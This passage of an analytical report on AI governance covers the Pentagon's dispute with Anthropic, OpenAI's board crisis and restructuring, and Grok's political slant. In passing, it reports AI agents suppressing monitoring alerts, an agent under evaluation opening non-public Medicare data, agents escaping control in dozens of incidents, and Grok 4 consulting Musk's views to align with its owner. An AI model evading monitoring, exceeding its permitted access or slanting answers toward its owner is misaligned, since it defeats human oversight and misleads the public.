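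A term allowing "all lawful uses" can therefore permit harmful ones. It also lets the department expand the permitted uses without renegotiating with the supplier, by revising a policy or adopting its lawyers' new interpretation of the law.

### What rival developers accepted

In January, Hegseth had ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. A developer that wants military business therefore has to accept the principle of "any lawful use", though it may still be able to negotiate the details.

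OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two principles very similar to Anthropic's: no domestic mass surveillance, and human responsibility for the use of force. The wording OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. A few days later OpenAI said it had added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data.

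If the Pentagon applies that last clause as written, it meets much of what Anthropic wanted on surveillance and makes the ban on Anthropic harder to explain. The clause on weapons is weaker because it depends on a policy that the Pentagon controls. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the government's business. He also wrote it before OpenAI announced the added clause.

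Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Former military secretaries, 149 former judges, and Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, also filed briefs supporting it. The docket lists one outside brief for the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

### Who should set the limits

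The case for the Pentagon starts from civilian control of the military. Citizens elect a president, who directs the armed forces within the law. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, someone nobody elected shares that command. Anthropic's restrictions may be sensible, but another company might object to defending an ally its owner dislikes. There is also a practical objection, because no commander would want to call a supplier for permission in the middle of an attack. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical military systems creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses.

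The president and the secretary can be held to account. Congress can summon Hegseth and cut his budget, courts can rule against him, and voters can punish the president's party, though Trump cannot run again. But Congress, courts and voters often lack the information they need, because military uses of AI are largely secret. A person whose purchased location data was run through a model will probably never know enough to sue. The department's own lawyers will usually be the first, and sometimes the only, people to decide whether a use is lawful.

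The government also needs to show that the Pentagon may damage a supplier's other business for refusing its terms, and the argument doesn't show this. It shows only that the Pentagon may insist on its terms and buy from someone else, which Lin accepted and Amodei offered to help with.

One argument for Anthropic's position is that a developer has tested its model and may know about failures that a customer doesn't, so it should refuse to sell the model for uses it can't handle safely, whatever the customer's rank. Another is that if software replaces many soldiers and analysts, fewer people will be able to refuse to cooperate, and the few companies that make the software will be among those who still can. The constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude extends this idea of refusing to cooperate to the model itself.

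But Amodei answers mainly to his board, his investors and an unusual trust that helps choose the board. The public cannot remove him. He decided which uses to rule out, and his restriction on surveillance covers only Americans, so it excludes most of the people US intelligence watches. A company could use the same freedom to refuse for selfish or partisan reasons.

His power was also much smaller than the word "veto" suggests. Anthropic could withhold its product, but it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop a model already in use, and OpenAI was ready to supply a substitute the same day. When several companies can supply a model, one company's refusal is more like a resignation than a veto. A refusal would bind the government if a single company had the only model good enough for a task, or if all the leading developers agreed on the same restrictions. It would then matter far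 more that voters cannot remove the people who run these companies.

The third view is that Congress should set the limits, rather than Hegseth or Amodei. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces and to control their funding. A statute could require a warrant before any agency uses AI to analyse purchased data about Americans, and could specify when a person must approve an attack. It would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model, and a new secretary could not rewrite it. The military could then use AI for anything lawful, and companies would have less reason to police their customers. Legislators debate in public and answer to voters, which gives them a better claim to set such limits than a chief executive or an appointed secretary.

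Their record is poor, however. Congress left the gap on purchased data open for years after agencies had disclosed it. Hegseth's notices omitted the explanation that section 3252 requires, and Anthropic had to sue to establish that he had broken the law. A president can veto a bill that limits him, and his party may not want to pass one. Even a good statute would need inspectors with access to secret systems, because nobody else could tell whether the military obeyed it. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents. This would provide some of the missing information but would not limit use.

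Until Congress acts, the limits depend on contracts, and therefore on whether a supplier can afford to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Anthropic could, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that the ban had done it much harm, noting that its reported valuation had passed $900 billion by September. A smaller company that depends on military contracts could not take the same risk. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat to national security.

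## OpenAI and who can overrule its chief executive

The public cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive, who decided which military uses of Claude to rule out, or Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats. OpenAI has since adopted a new structure, which it negotiated with two state attorneys general.

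### November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that made ChatGPT. The board had six members, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. The members chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive by majority vote. Investors had no say in this, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

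On Friday 17 November, the other four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. One of the four, Helen Toner, said the next year that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. If she is right, the directors had the power to judge him but lacked the information to do it well.

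Brockman resigned in protest. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to him and Altman and was ready to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, three days after voting to dismiss Altman. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back.

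The directors could legally have refused to give in and let the staff leave, because their duty was to the nonprofit's mission. But they would then have controlled a company with almost nobody to run it, while the people who knew how to build its models worked for Microsoft, which already had a licence to use those models. In selectorate theory's terms, the staff were essential supporters whom the board could not replace. The directors had not tried to win the staff over before acting, and afterwards told them too little to change their minds.

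The staff also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and might not have survived Altman's departure. So the episode is poor evidence that they had considered the board's complaint and rejected it. In March 2024, a law firm hired by the new board concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, and Altman rejoined the board.

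### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's next plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control altogether. It dropped the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Both have legal authority over charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", since its mission is to benefit everyone.

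Under the structure they accepted in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest.

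These percentages say little about who is in charge, because the Foundation also holds a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Three bodies could therefore act against Altman:

1. The company's board can dismiss him.
2. If it won't, the Foundation's board can replace the company's directors with people who will.
3. If the Foundation's board neglects its duties to the mission, an attorney general can take it to court.

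The second step is the weak one because the two boards overlap. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, reports that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's power matters most when the company's directors are backing Altman. A majority of the Foundation's board is six, so even if both of the other directors wanted to intervene, they would need four colleagues to vote against a position those colleagues may have just taken as company directors.

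The attorneys general added conditions meant to make up for this. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets them out in most detail:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter at the time of the deal, may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.
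- The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or the loss of its own right to appoint directors.
- Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

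The safety committee is the most promising of these, because it can stop something specific without dismissing anyone. The 21-day rule gives California time to sue but not a veto. The Foundation may also surrender its Class N stock if its board chooses. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent.

In November 2023, the nonprofit's board tried to impose its values on the business by dismissing Altman. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen overlooks this when he tells The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory" because it has never been seen to impose those values. The attempt suggests a different problem, that the board needs the staff to accept Altman's dismissal, and the new structure does little to solve it.

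### Musk's lawsuit and the stock-market listing

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, asked a federal court to remove Altman, which the board had failed to do. He also asked it to remove Brockman, undo the restructuring and make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. Musk then announced an appeal (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*).

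Musk was poorly placed to enforce a charity's mission because he owns a competitor, xAI. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit an attempt at sabotage. But the trial revealed hundreds of pages of private emails, messages and meeting notes. During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI because of the new evidence, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

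OpenAI is not yet a listed company, but it filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. In November, Brockman said it would be ready to go public in 2027 but gave no date, according to Vedomosti's *OpenAI будет готова к IPO в 2027 году* (2026).

A stock market listing would give the public more information about OpenAI, because listed companies must publish audited accounts and disclose serious risks, and shareholders can sue over false statements. But it would not give new shareholders the usual power to elect directors. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board through its Class N stock. This protects the mission from investors who want faster profits, but it also means that investors who thought Altman reckless could do little except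 sell their shares.

### Anthropic's trust and Meta's founder shares

Anthropic gives part of this power to people outside the company. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, they can select and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. The trustees are therefore more independent of the company than the directors of OpenAI's Foundation. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic applied in October 2026 to list on Nasdaq, so it may soon have many more shareholders.

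At Meta, which owns Facebook and also develops AI models, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes. He owns about 14% of the shares but has about 62% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and other people's carry one. He can therefore win any shareholder election even if everyone else votes against him.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
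| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The company's board | The company's board | The company's board |
| Who can replace that board? | The Foundation's board | The trust for a majority of seats, once fully in force | Zuckerberg |
| Who can change this arrangement? | The Foundation's board, after notifying the attorneys general | A large supermajority of shareholders | Nobody, without Zuckerberg's consent |

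Meta's board could legally vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace the directors and have the new ones reappoint him. Supporters of founder control say it lets a company make long-term investments that impatient shareholders would block, but this business argument doesn't address the concern that the founder himself is the danger.

On paper, Anthropic's design is the best of the three at separating the chief executive from the people who can replace his board. The trust has never publicly tried to overrule Amodei, so nobody outside the company knows how the design would work in a crisis. If the trust did try, he too could ask his staff to back him, and a rival might offer them all jobs.

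### What leverage employees still have

In 2023 OpenAI's employees had more power over the company than its directors did, and they used it to protect the chief executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him. Hume's argument suggests that people can restrain a leader by refusing to cooperate, but employees can also use that refusal to shield a leader from oversight. Which they do depends on whom they trust and what they stand to lose.

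In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies also called for caution by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the pace of AI development. They outnumbered the signatories of the 2023 OpenAI letter but had less leverage. The 2023 signatories made up over 90% of a single company, demanded one specific decision, and had jobs waiting elsewhere. OpenAI alone now employs several thousand people, so 1,100 signatories across the industry are a minority that companies could replace if they had to. Their request was also much harder to grant than the reinstatement of a chief executive, which a board can approve overnight. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

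Employees can only act on what they know, and can only warn others if they are free to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten to take away departing employees' vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped these terms after Vox published them.

AI could weaken this check further by doing more of the employees' work, just as it could let a ruler keep only the officers willing to obey him. If the 700 signatories had left in 2023, the 70 or so people who remained would each have had to do the work of 11, which was impossible at the time. If AI agents make it possible, employees will no longer be able to restrain a chief executive by threatening to leave.

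This hasn't happened yet, and there are reasons to think it will be gradual. Writing code is only part of what these companies do, and the people who decide which experiments are worth running may be among the last AI can replace. A few of them could gain influence, like the dozen irreplaceable engineers in the earlier example from selectorate theory. Executives also need staff to supervise agents they can't fully trust. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents become reliable, companies will need fewer human supervisors, and fewer people will be in a position to notice and report misconduct.

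Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees in 2023 made their threat to leave believable, because Microsoft had the computers and the rights to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft gave up some privileges in the restructuring, but Fortune (2025) reported that it keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until artificial general intelligence is verified, whichever comes first. A second mass departure to Microsoft is therefore still possible, but the employees would again depend on a large company having its own reasons to hire them.

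### The Medicare portal and the Australian hearing

Outsiders have to restrain a company when its own people do not, and an incident in Australia shows how hard this can be. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, which was searching for answers to its task. The company says the agent saw no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address.

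That was 12 weeks after the breach. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare and now handles the Robodebt repayments, had not noticed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first.

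A joint parliamentary committee on AI, with 12 members from the government, the opposition and the independents, questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised, and said OpenAI would in future notify those affected at once, even if its information was incomplete. He said OpenAI was also monitoring models in real time during training, which had let it warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported that he also supported a legal duty to disclose such incidents.

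Altman declined to attend. Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses and demand documents, and either house can jail a person for up to six months for refusing to comply. But a summons is hard to enforce against someone who stays in California. The largest fine for a company in contempt is A$25,000. OpenAI says it is spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents, so the fine would cover less than an hour of that search.

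The committee could ask questions in public and recommend new laws, but it could not punish the breach itself, order OpenAI to test its models differently, or send inspectors into its data centres. The hearing produced admissions and specific promises that Australians can now hold OpenAI to. But nearly everything the committee knew about the incident came from OpenAI, and it could not independently check whether the company had left anything out. The government, which has more power than the committee, is investigating whether OpenAI broke Australian law and considering whether to make companies report such incidents.

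### California's lawsuit

California can compel much more, because OpenAI's headquarters, executives and most important records are there. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the company and the Foundation, alleging that they had misled the public about safety and that they had tested dangerous models without proper supervision, leading to the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

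The case also shows the limits of the 2025 agreement. OpenAI had promised Bonta's office regular meetings and timely information about its operations. A year later, his office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta is suing under laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, which would apply to any company, whether or not a nonprofit controls it.

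Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company that investors valued at $852 billion earlier in the year. The court could reach a far higher figure by counting every customer who was misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more, because a judge can enforce it with further penalties. OpenAI replies that Bonta is singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

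Bonta has not asked the court to remove Altman. In a separate lawsuit, Florida's Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for harm to people in Florida.

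## Grok and its owner's influence on what it tells the public

Elon Musk controls both xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, and the social network X, where users can bring Grok into a public argument by tagging its account. In 2025 Grok made unprompted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, praised Hitler, and searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI described all three as mistakes, but they still help show how a chatbot's owner can change its political answers.

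### Training, instructions and sources

A controller can shape a chatbot's answers in three places, one of which is training. Developers train a model on huge amounts of text and then reward the answers they prefer. If the people grading the answers favour one political view, the model will tend to express it on other subjects too. Retraining takes time and money, and it produces a vast set of numbers in which an outsider can read little.

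Standing instructions, usually called the system prompt, are much quicker to change. The company puts this text in front of every conversation, and users normally don't see it. One added sentence can alter millions of answers within minutes. But the instructions are in plain language, so anyone who obtains them can check what the company asked for.

The third way an owner can influence a chatbot's answers is through the choice of sources. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and even a faithful summary of the results can mislead people if they all come from one side.

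Newspaper owners have long influenced political coverage, but they need editors and reporters to cooperate, and some of them resign or reveal what the owner asked for. The owner of a chatbot like Grok needs only one employee with the right access to change its standing instructions.

### The South Africa remarks

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone at xAI changed an instruction to Grok. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, the company called this an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then answered harmless questions on X with remarks about "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans are victims of an organised campaign of killing.

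So by xAI's own account, someone made the change deliberately, though without the company's approval. Grok probably brought up the subject more often than intended, since anyone hoping to slant its answers about South Africa would have wanted to keep the topic out of unrelated conversations, such as ones about baseball.

xAI did not say who made the change. Musk grew up in South Africa and had made similar claims himself, which is a reason for suspicion but no evidence that he ordered the change or knew about it. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. On that occasion the new instruction told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

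The company promised tighter checks on employees' edits. According to IT-Online, it also promised to publish Grok's instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

### The antisemitic posts

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made sweeping remarks about people with Jewish surnames. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had brought old instructions back into use. The update ran for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. The Decoder explains that the old instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, so a hateful post could draw a hateful reply. xAI said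 the underlying model was not to blame.

xAI wanted Grok to be less cautious. Musk had complained that it repeated the views of established media, and days before the scandal over Grok's praise of Hitler, the company had told it, in its published instructions, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI deleted that line during the scandal. Nobody has shown that anyone at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, and making it do so would have been commercially foolish in the week the company launched a new model.

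The antisemitism therefore looks like an unintended result of deliberate efforts to make Grok more provocative. No one has proven how much each instruction contributed, because outsiders cannot rerun the system as it stood that night.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4 came out the same week, and users soon noticed that it often looked up Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Musk's views. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reported the same behaviour on his first attempt, when he demanded a one-word answer on which side Grok supported. Others saw it with questions about abortion and immigration.

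This time the standing instructions did not mention Musk. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting political slant in language models, reprints them. They allow Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan reply and instead pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint."

xAI's explanation, as quoted by Willison, was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that xAI had made it, the model then looked for what xAI or Musk had said, in order to align itself with the company. That is plausible, and Willison had guessed something similar. But it leaves open whether xAI had rewarded answers that Musk would like during training, which could produce the same behaviour without leaving any trace in the instructions. xAI responded by editing the instructions. That may stop the searches without changing whatever in the training led to them.

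If xAI's account is right, this episode is in one way the most troubling of the three, because no employee had to do anything improper. A model that has information about who owns it may give answers that follow the owner's views, even if nobody instructed it to.

Musk has also intervened openly. On 10 July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok answered low birth rates. The New York Times later asked several versions of Grok 41 survey questions about politics. By mid-July, the answers to more than half had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left. Musk can evidently change Grok's politics, but not precisely.

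Musk's defence is that he is correcting a slant that was already there. In a post that Maginative reproduces, he complains that the internet contains far more left-wing rubbish than right-wing. He has a point, because internet text is not neutral and every developer decides which answers to reward. But someone correcting uneven training data would measure the slant and adjust for it across many subjects. Changing an individual answer because the owner dislikes it is hard to defend on those grounds.

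### Grokipedia

The best evidence from 2026 concerns Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model. The company launched it in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Grokipedia is easier to study than private chats because anyone can compare its entries with Wikipedia's. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia's entries on members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament tended to use weaker sources than Wikipedia's. The entry on Keir Starmer repeated an accusation that Musk himself had made about Starmer's time as chief prosecutor.

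Koch and Posztos (2026) ran a much larger test in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, comparing the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and Grokipedia. They used software that estimates from each sentence how likely its author is to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. They call the difference between these estimates "lean" and measured how far it shifts between the two sites. In their February sample, 89% of Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia, but only 53% of Democratic ones did.

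This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos found a different pattern among the 1,022 politicians who had voting records in Congress. The shift to the right was roughly

0.067 + 0.227 × ideology

where ideology runs from about −1 for the most liberal voting record to +1 for the most conservative. A Republican at 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right. A Democrat at −0.3 hardly moves, and one at −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left. Grokipedia thus exaggerates the differences between politicians, perhaps because the model writes about each of them in the voice of their supporters.

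Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia favoured candidates whom Musk's political action committee had backed. Grokipedia shifted 27 Republicans in those candidates' races only 0.016 further than 31 Republicans in comparable races, a difference that could easily be chance. This is decent evidence against blatant favouritism, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest amount. Grokipedia is still not neutral, because the formula moves a politician at the exact centre to the right. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a separate audit that used language models as judges, reported a bias in favour of most politicians, especially those on the economic right, and less favourable treatment of social liberals.

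The software that Koch and Posztos used cannot distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions, so some of the lean they measured may be accurate description. That is a hard way to explain one of their examples, in which Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia first calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

### Whether chatbots change minds

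An owner's influence over a chatbot matters politically only if the chatbot influences its users. Two large studies published in December 2025 suggest that chatbots can influence their users, at least when someone instructs them to persuade.

In their *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues recruited voters before three national elections and randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates (summarised in Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). Among 2,306 Americans in 2024, the chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of campaign adverts tested in earlier elections. The chatbot for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

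In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They collected nearly 77,000 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, despite widespread worry about personalised propaganda. Developers' choices in training and instructions mattered much more. For instance, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

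An earlier study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that neither conversing with people nor tailoring messages to them made AI clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two studies largely agree on tailoring, but they differ on conversation, where the larger study is probably the better guide for the models it tested.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They first released the study in June and later added a follow-up survey. British volunteers rated a policy, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether they were talking to a person or a machine, and rated it again. The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

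| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 points |
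| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 points |

The AI also raised more money. After talking to it, people gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the comparison group did. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7 pence. The sums were small, but people were giving away their own money, so they were doing more than telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

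### Persuasion and accuracy

The AI lost its advantage when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages, which suggests that the advantage came from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits, and about 12 when it had to write like a human. The earlier experiments also suggest this, since the most effective of eight strategies was telling the model to provide facts and evidence.

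Those instructions made the models less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 62% of GPT-4o's claims as accurate when it was instructed to use information, and 78% when it had other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. Nearly 30% of the claims made with that combination would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

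The falsehoods do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both December studies, suspects that a model pushed for more and more facts runs out of true ones and starts inventing them.

The audience cannot tell when a model's claims are false. In the 2026 study, people's sense that their partner had lied had almost nothing to do with how many of its claims were false, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. The *Nature* study found that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries, even though, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports, they were told to stick to facts. Accuracy therefore depends mostly on whoever trains and instructs the model. An owner can also slant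 its answers without using falsehoods, because a selection of true facts can mislead just as well.

### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a second donation about four and a half months later.

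Very little of a single conversation's effect remains after most of a year. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

### Attention, and people who already use chatbots

Sceptics reply that few people would choose to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a campaign's chatbot. Rand himself says that getting people to engage is a high bar. Users who dislike a chatbot's politics can also switch to another. Real campaigns have struggled to change votes too. In 2018 political scientists pooled 49 field experiments on American campaign contact, and their best estimate of its persuasive effect in general elections was zero. The chatbot experiments measured attitudes, intentions and small donations, but not votes.

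This is a strong reply to fears about campaign chatbots, but a weaker one to fears about the owner of a chatbot that people consult every day, because that owner already has their attention. Someone who asks Grok whether a story about immigration is true has chosen the subject, wants an answer and doesn't expect to be persuaded of anything.

Switching also helps less than it seems to. Users have to notice a slant before they can leave because of it, and people in the experiments were poor at spotting even false claims. When one user asks Grok a question on X, everyone reading the thread sees the answer, including people who would never use Grok. People who leave xAI's products can still encounter its content elsewhere, since other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, according to figures that Koch and Posztos quote.

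The experiments probably overstate the effect of everyday answers with a slight slant, which are much less persuasive than a chatbot instructed to persuade. People are also harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased, according to a 2026 experiment (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*). Many people know Musk's politics, and those who distrust him are likely to discount what Grok tells them. A company with a more neutral reputation could slant its answers to greater effect.

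Suppose 30 million people vote in an election and a tenth of them ask the same chatbot about politics. If its slant makes one in a hundred of those users switch from one main candidate to the other, 30,000 people change their vote and the margin changes by 60,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. That would decide only a very close election, but the chatbot's owner could exert the same influence on every issue, all year round, at almost no cost.

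Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access to AI does not remove this power. If every party uses the same few models, the companies that supply them can still decide which positions the models will argue for. Cheap persuasive AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, but these smaller groups would also depend on what the suppliers allowed.

### Disclosure, outside tests and competition

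Published instructions have already helped reporters, who could see the line about politically incorrect claims and when xAI removed it. But publication is voluntary, and outsiders have no simple way to confirm that the published text is all the model receives. In July 2025, for example, the instructions that xAI blamed came back through a separate piece of code. Publishing instructions also doesn't reveal how a model was trained, and Grok 4 may have acquired its tendency to consult Musk's opinions during training.

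Outside tests can partly fill that gap because they examine the answers themselves. Howard and Willison needed only an ordinary subscription, but they were lucky that Grok 4 displayed its searches. *Don't Change My View* proposes a method that doesn't require this. Testers put many related questions to a chatbot at different times and look for statistical shifts in the answers, without access to the model's internals. This can reveal that a company has changed something, but not who changed it or why. The method is best at detecting a slant that appears in ordinary conversations, and would be much worse at detecting a secret loyalty that affects answers only in rare situations.

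Press coverage produced the quickest results. In each of the 2025 episodes, xAI explained itself publicly and changed something within days. But those were embarrassing failures, and a consistent, moderate slant would give reporters much less to write about. Competition gives xAI a commercial reason to avoid such scandals, but some customers may want a chatbot that shares their politics, and companies will sell them one.

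### Regulators in Europe and Britain

Governments have reacted to Grok mainly over offensive and illegal content. After the July 2025 episode, Poland raised Grok's insults to Polish politicians with the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's output for insulting President Erdoğan, as Maginative reported. The Turkish response shows the danger of giving governments power over a chatbot's political answers, because a president who can block criticism of himself is harder to challenge.

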